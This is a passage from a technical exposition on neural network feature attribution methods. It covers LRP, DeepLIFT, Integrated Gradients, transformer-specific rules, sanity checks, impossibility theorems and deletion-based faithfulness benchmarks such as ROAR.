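For ReLU and tanh, $\phi(z)/z$ is the average slope between 0 and $z$. This is not true of functions that don't pass through the origin. The sigmoid function equals 0.5 at zero, so at $z = 0.01$ its slope is about 0.25 but the ratio is about 50. In networks with sigmoids, Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP concentrated its scores on a few features and didn't produce a meaningful map.

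DeepLIFT also uses average slopes, but it averages at each nonlinear function separately and multiplies the averages together, whereas Integrated Gradients averages the derivative of the whole network. A product of averages generally differs from the average of a product, so DeepLIFT only approximates Integrated Gradients. The approximation was usually close in tests by Ancona and colleagues, but it broke down on an LSTM, a type of recurrent network whose gates multiply signals together.

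### When the network multiplies

Ancona and colleagues trace this failure to a small function:

$$h(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

The function equals 1 at the input $(2, 1)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$, so the attributions should sum to 1. For $x_1$, the first ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the ratio of output change to input change is 0.5. The derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, here 1, so DeepLIFT gives $x_1$ a score of $2 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 1$. For $x_2$, the ratio is 1 and the other factor is again 1, so its score is also 1.

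Integrated Gradients follows the points $(2\alpha, \alpha)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 0 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha$ after that. Its average over the path is 0.375, and multiplying by $x_1 = 2$ gives a score of 0.75. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is 0 until the same point and $2\alpha - 1$ after it, which gives $x_2$ a score of 0.25.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
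| Gradient × Input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

DeepLIFT counts the product twice. It credits each factor as if the other had been at its full value all along.

Transformers multiply computed quantities in every layer. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream at each position. The dot product of one position's query with another's key is an attention score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Many models also have gated feed-forward sublayers, which multiply together two lists of numbers computed from the same input. Layer normalization divides the stream by its standard deviation, so every number in the stream affects the scale of all the others.

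In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) work through a case where a query and a key both depend on the same input. If the input is 3 and the two weights are 4 and 5, the query is 12, the key is 15, and their product is 180. Setting the input to zero would lower the product by 180. But the derivative of the product with respect to the input is $4 \times 15 + 12 \times 5 = 120$, and multiplying it by 3 gives 360, twice the true change.

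### Rules for transformers

Three recent methods correct the backward pass at such steps. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended LRP to the whole transformer. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, used LRP rules to estimate the effects of internal components, and Edin and colleagues proposed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) for the same purpose. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, describe all three as manual modifications of the backward pass in Gradient × Input. Written as changes to the derivative, in the manner of Ancona and colleagues, the rules are:

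| Step | AttnLRP | RelP, as tested | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Divisor held constant | Divisor held constant | Divisor held constant |
| Activation function | $\phi(z)/z$ | $\phi(z)/z$ | Ordinary derivative |
| Query times key | Halved | Ordinary derivative | Halved |
| Softmax | Ordinary derivative | Ordinary derivative | Derivative at a higher temperature |
| Attention weight times value | Halved | Ordinary derivative | Halved |
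| Gated feed-forward product | Halved | Halved | Halved |

All three methods treat the divisor in normalization as a constant. A simplified normalization that divides a vector by its length shows why. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so its first output is 0.6. For this output, Gradient × Input gives the two entries scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero because doubling the whole vector leaves the output unchanged. With the length fixed at 5, the scores are 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output. According to Achtibat and colleagues, an LRP rule based on the ordinary derivative would lose over 99% of the relevance at each normalization in a real transformer.

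Edin and colleagues give another reason to hold the normalization divisor constant. Deleting one component's output shrinks the residual stream, and normalization then amplifies everything that remains, which makes the deleted component look unimportant. With the divisor held constant, the score measures the component's contribution before this amplification, so it no longer predicts the effect of an ordinary deletion.

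AttnLRP and RelP use the ratio from ε-LRP for activation functions. The danger with sigmoids doesn't arise here. GELU, a common activation function, multiplies $z$ by a number between 0 and 1, and the ratio is that number. Some early versions of LRP for transformers avoided handling activation functions by leaving the feed-forward sublayers out of the redistribution, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out.

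#### Products

Halving the derivative at a product removes the double counting. In the query and key example it turns 360 into 180, and in Ancona's function it turns DeepLIFT's scores into 0.5 and 0.5. Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split from Shapley values with a baseline of zero. The reasoning is the same as for the bicycle's frame and wheels, because a product is zero if either factor is missing.

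The equal split is too simple for components that contribute more to one factor than to the other, as Edin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a head's output affects the query in the example but not the key. Removing that output would lower the product by 180. The ordinary gradient predicts this correctly, but halving the gradient gives 90.

The scores from the equal split can also depend on how a programmer orders the calculation. For example, if a network computes $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$ by first multiplying 2 by 3, the rule gives half of the 24 to the 4 and splits the rest equally, so the scores for 2, 3 and 4 are 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they are 12, 6 and 6. Both orders compute the same function, so the different scores violate implementation invariance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that AttnLRP's product rules have this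 fault and confirms it in experiments with a simplified form of attention.

#### Softmax

An earlier method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants. This avoids propagating relevance through the softmax, but it can't explain why a head attended where it did. AttnLRP propagates relevance through the softmax using its ordinary derivative and assigns part of the relevance to a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues justify the bias term by noting that a softmax gives positive weights even when all its inputs are zero.

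GIM changes the derivative because the ordinary one can vanish at influential attention scores. Let $s_k$ be the attention weight of position $k$, and let $g_k$ be the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. The derivative with respect to the score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Suppose a head attends equally to two positions with the same value, and hardly at all to a third. Lowering the score of one position moves its weight to the other, which supplies the same information, so the output barely changes. In the formula, $g_j - g_k$ is zero for the two important positions, and $s_k$ is tiny for the third. Only lowering both scores together would have a large effect. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and found an average of between 65 and 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset.

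GIM recomputes the softmax during the backward pass with each score divided by a temperature of 2, which evens out the weights. If the three scores are 5, 5 and 0, the third position's weight rises from 0.003 to 0.039. The derivative for the first score grows with it, because only the third position differs from the first. Edin and colleagues found that these modified derivatives predict the effect of changing several scores together better than ordinary gradients do. That effect is the right one to predict for some interventions but not others. They assume that a change always affects all the interacting scores, but concede that this assumption can fail.

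#### How much the rules help

Achtibat and colleagues tested their rules on the language model Llama 2 7B by replacing input tokens in order of their scores, either most relevant first or least relevant first, and tracking the prediction. A larger gap between the two prediction curves means a better ranking. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia, the gap was 10.93 for AttnLRP, 7.85 for CP-LRP, 4.05 for Integrated Gradients and 0.18 for Gradient × Input. A method that combines attention maps with gradients reached 9.79, so most of the improvement was possible without LRP.

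In the GPT-2 models, which have no gated sublayers, RelP applied only its rules for normalization and activation functions, so those results isolate the effect of these two rules. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared estimates from RelP and from ordinary gradients with activation patching, on a task where the model must choose between two names. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for ordinary gradients and 0.956 for RelP. Across eight models and three kinds of component, RelP did better in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small, where ordinary gradients already reached 0.979.

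Edin and colleagues removed GIM's modifications one at a time and measured how far the output dropped when they deleted the highest-scoring tokens. For Gemma-2 2B on yes/no questions, the drop was 0.59 with the full method, 0.37 without the constant divisor, 0.09 without halving, and 0.53 without the softmax change. For some model and dataset combinations, the drop was larger without the softmax change. On this measure, correcting products and normalization matters much more than correcting self-repair.

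None of these rules accounts for positional encoding, the signal that gives a transformer each token's position in the text. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing methods therefore lose a distinct kind of relevance and violate the principle that relevance should be conserved.

### Backward passes that ignore the output

Other modified backward passes discard negative derivatives. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU passes the derivative back only if its input was positive during the forward pass. DeconvNet, an early visualization method, instead passes the derivative back only if the derivative itself is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both the input and the derivative to be positive. Its maps are much crisper than raw gradients and often look like a clean drawing of the object.

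*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) compared raw gradient and guided backpropagation maps for a picture of a tabby cat on a trained image classifier. Changing the target output from the cat's logit to that of a randomly chosen class greatly changed the raw gradient but left the guided backpropagation map almost the same.

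They explained this with a network that has one layer of random convolutional filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image. For each patch of the image, guided backpropagation adds up the filters that responded to it, using only positive coefficients. A random filter responds only if it points partly in the direction of the patch. When many such filters are added, their other parts cancel and the patch remains. With enough filters, the map is approximately the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain. About a thousand small filters are enough for a good copy. Ordinary gradients use coefficients of both signs, so they produce random noise, as one would expect from an untrained network. The theorem doesn't apply directly to trained weights, but it shows that a crisp outline can appear without any learning.

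Versions of LRP that use the $z^+$-rule fail for a different reason. This rule distributes relevance only among positive contributions, so in the earlier example with contributions of 6 and −2, the first input would receive all the relevance. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) noted that each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. They proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector.

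A small matrix shows how quickly this happens:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}0.7 & 0.4\\ 0.3 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose one class starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, a second class starts with all of it on the second neuron, and every layer multiplies the relevance by $M$. After one layer, the first neuron has relevance 0.7 for the first class and 0.4 for the second. After five layers, it has 0.572 and 0.570. The map now barely depends on which class it started from, even though the last layers decide the class.

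Sixt and colleagues also found this in practice. On a trained classifier, the $z^+$ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. Randomization tests confirmed that several other modified methods, including guided backpropagation, also ignored the later layers. DeepLIFT was the only modified method to pass these tests. It lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and it failed when Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing. The basic form of LRP also does not ignore the later layers in ReLU networks, because there it equals Gradient × Input.

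Sarpong and Commey associate failed sanity checks with rule-modified backpropagation in general, but these exceptions suggest that the failures come specifically from losing negative evidence. In language models, AttnLRP, RelP and GIM all keep both positive and negative contributions at the linear steps, so the rank-one theorem doesn't apply to them. For image transformers, where ordinary LRP is too noisy, Achtibat and colleagues use a rule that gives extra weight to positive contributions. Adding it to CP-LRP raised the gap between the two removal curves from 2.53 to 6.06. Sixt and colleagues also found that versions of LRP with enough negative relevance to avoid the collapse produced rather noisy maps.

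Maps that ignore the class may still be useful. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes reading them as the input information that the network used in its decision, instead of as scores, and notes that such maps have helped to detect spurious correlations. On that reading, a clear outline of a cat can show what information the network used, but not whether it counted for or against "cat".

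## What one score per feature can and cannot capture

Instead of estimating a feature's contribution from slopes, one can remove the feature and measure how far the output falls. Ancona and colleagues compared the gradient methods with the simplest version of this idea, which they call Occlusion-1. It sets one feature at a time to zero and gives it the score

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without feature $i$. The score is exact for removing that one feature. But it takes a separate run of the network for every feature, and it can be a poor guide to removing several at once. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the map depended on the size of the squares, and it centred on the main subject only when they were large.

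Occlusion-1 and Integrated Gradients can disagree about the same prediction. For a handwritten zero, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, which is a good reason to call it a zero, and Occlusion-1 did not. To compare the two methods, Ancona and colleagues removed pixels in order of their scores and measured how the output changed. For roughly the first 20 pixels, the output changed faster with Occlusion-1's ranking. After that, it changed more with the ranking from Integrated Gradients. They suggest that removing several pixels from the middle together matters, even though no single one matters much.

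### Sensitivity-n

To test this systematically, Ancona and colleagues defined a property called Sensitivity-$n$. An attribution method satisfies it if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features, the scores add up to the change in the output when all the features in the set are removed:

$$\sum_{i \in S} R_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})$$

Occlusion-1 satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition. When $n$ is the total number of features, Sensitivity-$n$ is completeness, which Integrated Gradients satisfies. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* points out that, despite the similar names, Sensitivity-$n$ is unrelated to Sensitivity-max, which measures how stable a map is under small changes to the input.

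Each of these conditions is reasonable, but they can conflict. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so Sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 1. Removing both features also lowers the output from 1 to 0, so Sensitivity-2 requires the scores to add up to 1, but two scores of 1 add up to 2.

The opposite conflict arises when either feature alone is enough to produce the full output, as in $f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. At $(1, 1)$ the output is 1, and it stays at 1 unless both features are set to 0.

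| | $x_1x_2$ | $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Drop from removing either feature | 1 | 0 |
| Drop from removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Occlusion-1 scores | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated Gradients scores | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Integrated Gradients gives the same scores to two features that are both necessary as it does to two features that can replace each other. Occlusion-1 gives different scores in the two cases, but they add up to 2 when both features are necessary and 0 when either is enough, and the correct total is 1 in both cases. The problem grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features form 1,023 different non-empty sets, each with its own effect on the output, and a method that gives one score per feature has only ten numbers to describe those effects.

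### Proposition 4

Ancona and colleagues generalized this in their Proposition 4, which covers Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and Occlusion-1, all with a baseline of zero. These methods satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task's inputs. In that case, all five give identical scores.

To prove one direction, take a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i a_i x_i + b$. Every method gives feature $i$ the score $a_i x_i$, and removing a set of features lowers the output by exactly the sum of their scores. For the other direction, Ancona and colleagues argue that a nonlinear model must contain two features whose combined effect when removed together differs from the sum of their effects when removed separately. Since each feature has only one score, either Sensitivity-1 or Sensitivity-2 must fail.

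This second argument doesn't account for models such as $f = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, which is nonlinear although its features don't interact. At $(1, 1)$, Occlusion-1 and Integrated Gradients both give scores of 1 and 1, which correctly predict the effect of removing either feature or both. Gradient × Input gives 2 and 2, so the proposition still holds for the five methods taken together. But the example shows that one score per feature can work for a nonlinear model. It fails when features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another.

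Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, extended the near-linear case to a much wider family of methods. They considered any attribution method that is complete, gives zero to features the model ignores, and respects weighted sums of models. On a smooth model, its scores equal the gradient at some reference point times $x - x'$, plus a remainder. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the method responds smoothly to changes in the model, the size of the remainder is at most

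$$\frac{L\,d\,M}{2}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $M$ is the model's greatest curvature, and $L$ measures how strongly the scores respond when the model changes. With no curvature, the remainder is zero and all such methods reduce to Gradient × Input. The bound grows with the number of features, however, so for an image it can leave room for large disagreements unless the model is very nearly linear.

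### How the methods did on real networks

No method can satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ on a typical network, but some may come closer than others. Ancona and colleagues measured this by drawing 100 random sets of $n$ features for each input. For each set, they computed the sum of the scores and the actual change in the output. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the two across the sets, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. They averaged the correlation over about 1,000 inputs per dataset and repeated the test for values of $n$ from 1 to about 80% of the features. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) calls this kind of correlation "fidelity".

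The networks for handwritten digits used two architectures, each tried with four activation functions. The networks for photographs were a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and the much larger Inception V3. Those for film reviews were a shallow feed-forward model and an LSTM. Removing a word from a review meant setting its whole embedding to zero.

Occlusion-1 did best for the smallest sets of features, and its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew in every experiment. On simple models it stayed fairly high even for medium-sized sets. Ancona and colleagues recommend Occlusion-1 for finding the few most important features, and Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for the combined effects of many features. DeepLIFT stayed close to Integrated Gradients except on the LSTM. On one of the digit networks, Gradient × Input came closer to Occlusion-1 than the other gradient methods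 did, which suggests that each pixel's slope at the input was close to its average slope.

The feed-forward model for film reviews behaved almost linearly, so each word raised or lowered the output by about the same amount whatever the other words were. All the attribution methods agreed on this model, and their correlation was at its maximum for nearly every set size. The choice of method therefore hardly matters when a model is near-linear. Such a model isn't necessarily a bad one. This one classified 87.3% of the test reviews correctly, the same as the LSTM, which can take word order into account.

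On Inception V3, by contrast, all the gradient methods were poor at predicting even the sign of a pixel's effect. This is a serious weakness because correlation is more lenient than Sensitivity-$n$ itself. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the correlation unchanged, but the predicted changes would be ten times too large. The test also uses random sets of pixels, which are scattered over the picture and rarely cover a whole eye or wheel, so it provides little evidence about the effect of removing whole objects.

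### Choosing which removals to predict

If no set of scores can predict the effect of every removal, one can choose which removals matter and minimize the error on those. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure called infidelity, which is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change. The average is taken over a chosen distribution of changes to the input, which determines how much each change counts. For any fixed distribution, finding the best scores is a least-squares problem.

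For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, suppose removing the first feature, removing the second, and removing both are equally likely. By symmetry the two scores are equal, so the task is to find the number $r$ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{3}\Big(2(r - 1)^2 + (2r - 1)^2\Big)$$

If removing one feature and removing both all count, the best score for each feature is $r = 2/3$. These scores predict a drop of 2/3 for removing either feature and 4/3 for removing both, but the true drop is always 1. If only single removals count, the best scores are 1 and 1, as in Occlusion-1. If only removing both counts, any two scores that add up to 1 are equally good, including the 0.5 and 0.5 from Integrated Gradients. Occlusion-1 and Integrated Gradients disagree here because they suit different interventions.

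Scoring groups of features as well as single features removes the conflict. In $x_1x_2$, the pair can have a score of 1, which disappears when either feature is removed, while each single feature gets 0. In $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, each feature gets 1 and the pair gets −1, so removing one feature lowers the output by $1 - 1 = 0$ and removing both lowers it by $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. The drawback is the number of possible groups. A picture with 10,000 pixels has almost 50 million pairs, before counting larger groups.

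*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups can succeed. It proposes a network that learns useful groups during training, so that there is no need to list every possible group.

### The impossibility theorem

Many people who use attributions want to know the effect of changing a feature slightly rather than removing it, such as whether a slightly higher income would improve a loan applicant's score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that a large class of methods can do no better than random guessing on such questions, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values.

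The theorem assumes that the attributions are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score that its own function would give it. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough for a model's behaviour near the input to vary independently of its behaviour farther away, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

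Two small networks illustrate the proof. Let $x$ be the applicant's income on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the actual value is 1:

$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = 3x - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

Networks A and B both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the applicant's actual income, $x = 1$. Completeness requires the feature scores to sum to this change in output, so with income as the only feature, any complete method gives it a score of 1 in both networks. But at $x = 1$ the slope of $f_A$ is 1 and the slope of $f_B$ is −1, so a small rise in income helps the applicant in network A and hurts them in network B.

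Suppose someone has only the score and must guess whether a small rise would help. The two networks have the same score, so any rule, even a random one, must give "yes" with the same probability $p$ for both. The guess is then right with probability $p$ for network A and $1 - p$ for network B. These probabilities average 1/2, the same as for a coin toss that ignores the score.

The argument extends to models with many features because of linearity. Adding either $f_A$ or $f_B$ to the same functions of the other features gives the same scores for all features. The score doesn't have to be 1, since changing a function's value at the baseline, while leaving it unchanged near the input, can produce any score. So the output can rise, fall or stay flat around the input even when the score is large and positive.

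#### What remains possible

The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but not how often they do on networks people train in practice. In a nearly linear model, for example, the slope near the input is close to the average slope between the baseline and the input, so the score does indicate whether a small change in the feature raises or lowers the output.

Despite the theorem, complete attributions can still be right about what they measure, which is the change in output from the baseline. That change is 1 in both networks. The error lies in using a global attribution to predict the effect of a small change around the input, which requires a local one. The plain gradient correctly predicts that effect in both networks, and the theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't complete.

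For larger changes, the simplest approach is to run the network on the changed input. At an income of 1.1, network A outputs 1.1 and network B outputs 0.9. Bilodeau and colleagues found that, for a precisely stated task, repeated evaluations like these can outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated. Testing a few changes to one feature takes only a few runs, but the number of runs grows rapidly when many features can change together.

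Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could plausibly be. They proved that gradients are not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope at one point does not limit how the function behaves even a short distance away. They also proved that SHAP is not informative if the model could be any decision tree.

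The gradient can still be used to estimate the effect of changing a feature if we also assume a limit on how quickly the slope changes. Suppose the slope at the input is 1 and the second derivative never exceeds 0.5 in size. Then moving the feature by 0.1 must change the output by between 0.0975 and 0.1025. But for a real network, someone would have to establish such a bound, and the noisy gradients of image classifiers suggest that it would often be too large to help.

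### Optimizing the task directly

Bilodeau and colleagues called for methods that directly optimize the task a practitioner has in mind. Arora and colleagues present Matryoshka Attribution as one such method. It uses gradient descent on a loss the user chooses to learn a ranking of a network's components.

They also show that the method violates two premises of the impossibility theorem, completeness and linearity. It can't be complete because adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking and the training loss unchanged, so the sum of the scores carries no information. It also isn't linear, because a model's only component has nothing to be ranked against, and its score stays at its initial value of zero whatever the component does.

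A method that avoids the premises of an impossibility theorem can still fail. A learned ranking can do very well on the loss it was trained on and still mislead someone with a different question. Interactions also remain a problem, because a ranking's top two components must include its top one. Suppose the output is the larger of $0.6x_1$ and $x_2x_3$, and all three values are 1. The best single component to keep is $x_1$, which preserves an output of 0.6, but the best pair is $x_2$ and $x_3$, which preserves the full output of 1. No single ranking gives both answers, and although training can find the best compromise between set sizes, someone must decide how much each size counts.

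### Logits and the choice of target output

An attribution can also mislead because it explains the wrong number. Most of the methods described so far usually take a class's logit as the target output, but a classifier's predictions depend only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed how much room this leaves. If one adds the same function $g(x)$ to every logit, the softmax probabilities stay the same:

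$$\frac{e^{f_i(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels, so the new network makes exactly the same predictions for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything.

Suppose a network has the logits $2x_1$ for "dog" and $x_2$ for "cat", and the input is $(1, 1, 1)$. Adding $10x_3$ to both logits leaves the probability of "dog" at 0.73. Gradient × Input gives the following scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$:

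| Target output | Original network | After adding $10x_3$ to both logits |
|---|---|---|
| Dog logit | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 10 |
| Dog logit minus cat logit | 2, −1, 0 | 2, −1, 0 |
| Logarithm of the dog probability | 0.54, −0.27, 0 | 0.54, −0.27, 0 |

Measured by the dog logit, $x_3$ is now by far the most important feature, although it has no effect on any prediction. This measure also misses $x_2$, which affects the prediction by favouring "cat".

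*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. After a change of this kind, heatmaps based on the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, more or less regardless of the picture's class, while heatmaps based on the probabilities did not change. The problem can matter even if nobody tampers with the network. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could produce networks with the same outputs but very different logit gradients.

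The difference between two logits and the logarithm of a probability are both immune to the shift, but they answer different questions. A difference compares one class with one alternative. The gradient of the log-probability compares the class with all the others at once:

$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j$$

As the network becomes certain of class $i$, the sum approaches $\nabla f_i$, so the whole gradient approaches zero. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random variation from training can then easily dominate the remaining gradient. The gradient of the difference between two logits doesn't shrink in this way, so that difference is a better target for confident predictions if there is an obvious alternative. In their tests on language models, Arora and colleagues use the logit of the correct next token minus the logit of the answer to a contrasting prompt.

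Neither choice protects against rough gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret show that a small, rapid ripple, like the one in the earlier sine example, can also dominate the gradient of the loss.

#### Why logit gradients still look meaningful

Logit gradients usually highlight the object in the picture, which is surprising if they could be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a classifier's logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. Under this interpretation, each logit is, up to a constant, the log probability of the image given that class, and its gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of the class. Adding the same function $g$ of the input to every logit changes this implicit model but not the classifications.

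They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One network had an extra training objective that pulled its implicit model towards the real distribution of images, another had one that pushed it away, and a third had a simple penalty on large gradients. They then replaced the lowest-scoring pixels with the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy dropped. Gradients from the first and third networks were the best for identifying unimportant pixels, and those from the second were the worst.

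A further test used each network's gradients to pick pixels for an ordinary network. Gradients from the first and third networks did better than the ordinary network's own. This fits the idea that logit gradients partly describe images in general, not just one classifier's decisions. But the gradient penalty was not explicitly designed to model images and worked about as well, so some of the improvement may come from smoother gradients. Pulling the implicit model towards the data also reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%.

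Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers, and recommend that pixel-removal tests measure changes in probability or accuracy rather than in a logit. The same caution applies to Sensitivity-$n$. Adding the same very large linear function to every logit of a classifier makes each logit almost linear. Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion-1 would then all score close to 1 on the correlation test for every set size, even though the predictions and the interactions behind them would not change.

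## Checking attributions by deletion, randomization and planted answers

Researchers don't know in advance which parts of a real photograph or sentence a network relies on, so they have to test indirectly for faithfulness, meaning how well an attribution matches what the network computes. Most of these tests change the input, change the network, or use a case built so that the right answer is known.

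### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, the researcher replaces an input's features with a baseline value, from the highest attribution score to the lowest, and records the trained network's target output after each step. If the output falls quickly, the top-ranked features mattered. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores features in the same order, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly. Researchers usually summarize each curve by the area under it.

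*Interpreting Interpretations* (Wang, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) uses a small model to show why one of these tests isn't enough. The model outputs the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$ and ignores $x_3$. All three inputs are 1, and deleting an input sets it to 0.

| Ranking, highest score first | Output during deletion | Output during insertion |
|---|---|---|
| A: $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
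| B: $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| C: $x_3, x_2, x_1$ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

Deletion can't distinguish B from C, although C puts the useless input first. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ is necessary, because each can replace the other, so deleting only one has no effect. Insertion distinguishes B from C, because $x_1$ is sufficient by itself, but it can't distinguish A from B. On image classifiers, Wang, Mardziel and colleagues found no attribution method that was best at identifying both necessary and sufficient pixels.

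Both tests also use only the ranking of the scores, not their size. For $2x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, scores of 2 and 1 give the same curves as scores of 200 and 1. Sensitivity-$n$ takes size into account, and so does a measure that Wang, Mardziel and colleagues propose. Their measure deletes two sets of pixels with the same total score, one from the top of the ranking and one from the bottom, and compares the resulting outputs.

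A more serious problem is that a picture with many deleted pixels is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect by randomly deleting 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of an ordinary trained network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on pictures altered this way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information therefore remained, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures. A deletion curve can be steep for the same reason.

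### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues addressed this problem by retraining the network after each round of deletion. Their benchmark, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. An attribution method scores better when these networks have lower test accuracy. They tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three image datasets, with five training runs for each altered dataset, and compared the results with two rankings that don't use the network, a random one and one from an edge detector.

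Gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averaged 15 noisy maps, didn't help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each map before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance across the maps, both did far better than random.

The signs of the scores may explain a small part of this. The plain methods rank pixels by signed score, so pixels with strongly negative scores come last and stay in the picture. Squaring the scores without averaging moved all three methods slightly ahead of random, but SmoothGrad-Squared improved them much more.

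Integrated Gradients also did poorly in later experiments on CIFAR-10. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports a similarly poor result and notes that Integrated Gradients still satisfies completeness. Both can be true because completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. The 2019 study compared eight methods at five deletion levels with three runs each, which took 120 training runs, too many to repeat on ImageNet.

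#### What retraining changes

Retraining removes one confusion and introduces another, because the retrained network isn't the network that the attribution explains. Suppose the task is to recover a signal $z$ from three features that share some noise $n$:

$$x_1 = z + n, \qquad x_2 = n, \qquad x_3 = n$$

A trained model might compute $x_1 - (x_2 + x_3)/2$, which equals $z$. Setting $x_2$ to zero changes its output to $z + n/2$, so this model uses $x_2$. But a model retrained without $x_2$ can recover $z$ by computing $x_1 - x_3$, so ROAR would count $x_2$ as unimportant.

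The same issue affects an experiment that Hooker and colleagues used to justify retraining. They made artificial data with 16 features, all containing shared noise and four also containing the signal. When they deleted the other 12 features first, a linear model's performance soon fell if they didn't retrain it, while ROAR showed no loss until all 12 were gone. They treated the early drop as an error caused by not retraining. However, a linear model fitted to such data generally gives weight to those 12 features too, because they help cancel the noise, so some of the drop correctly reflected the model's use of them.

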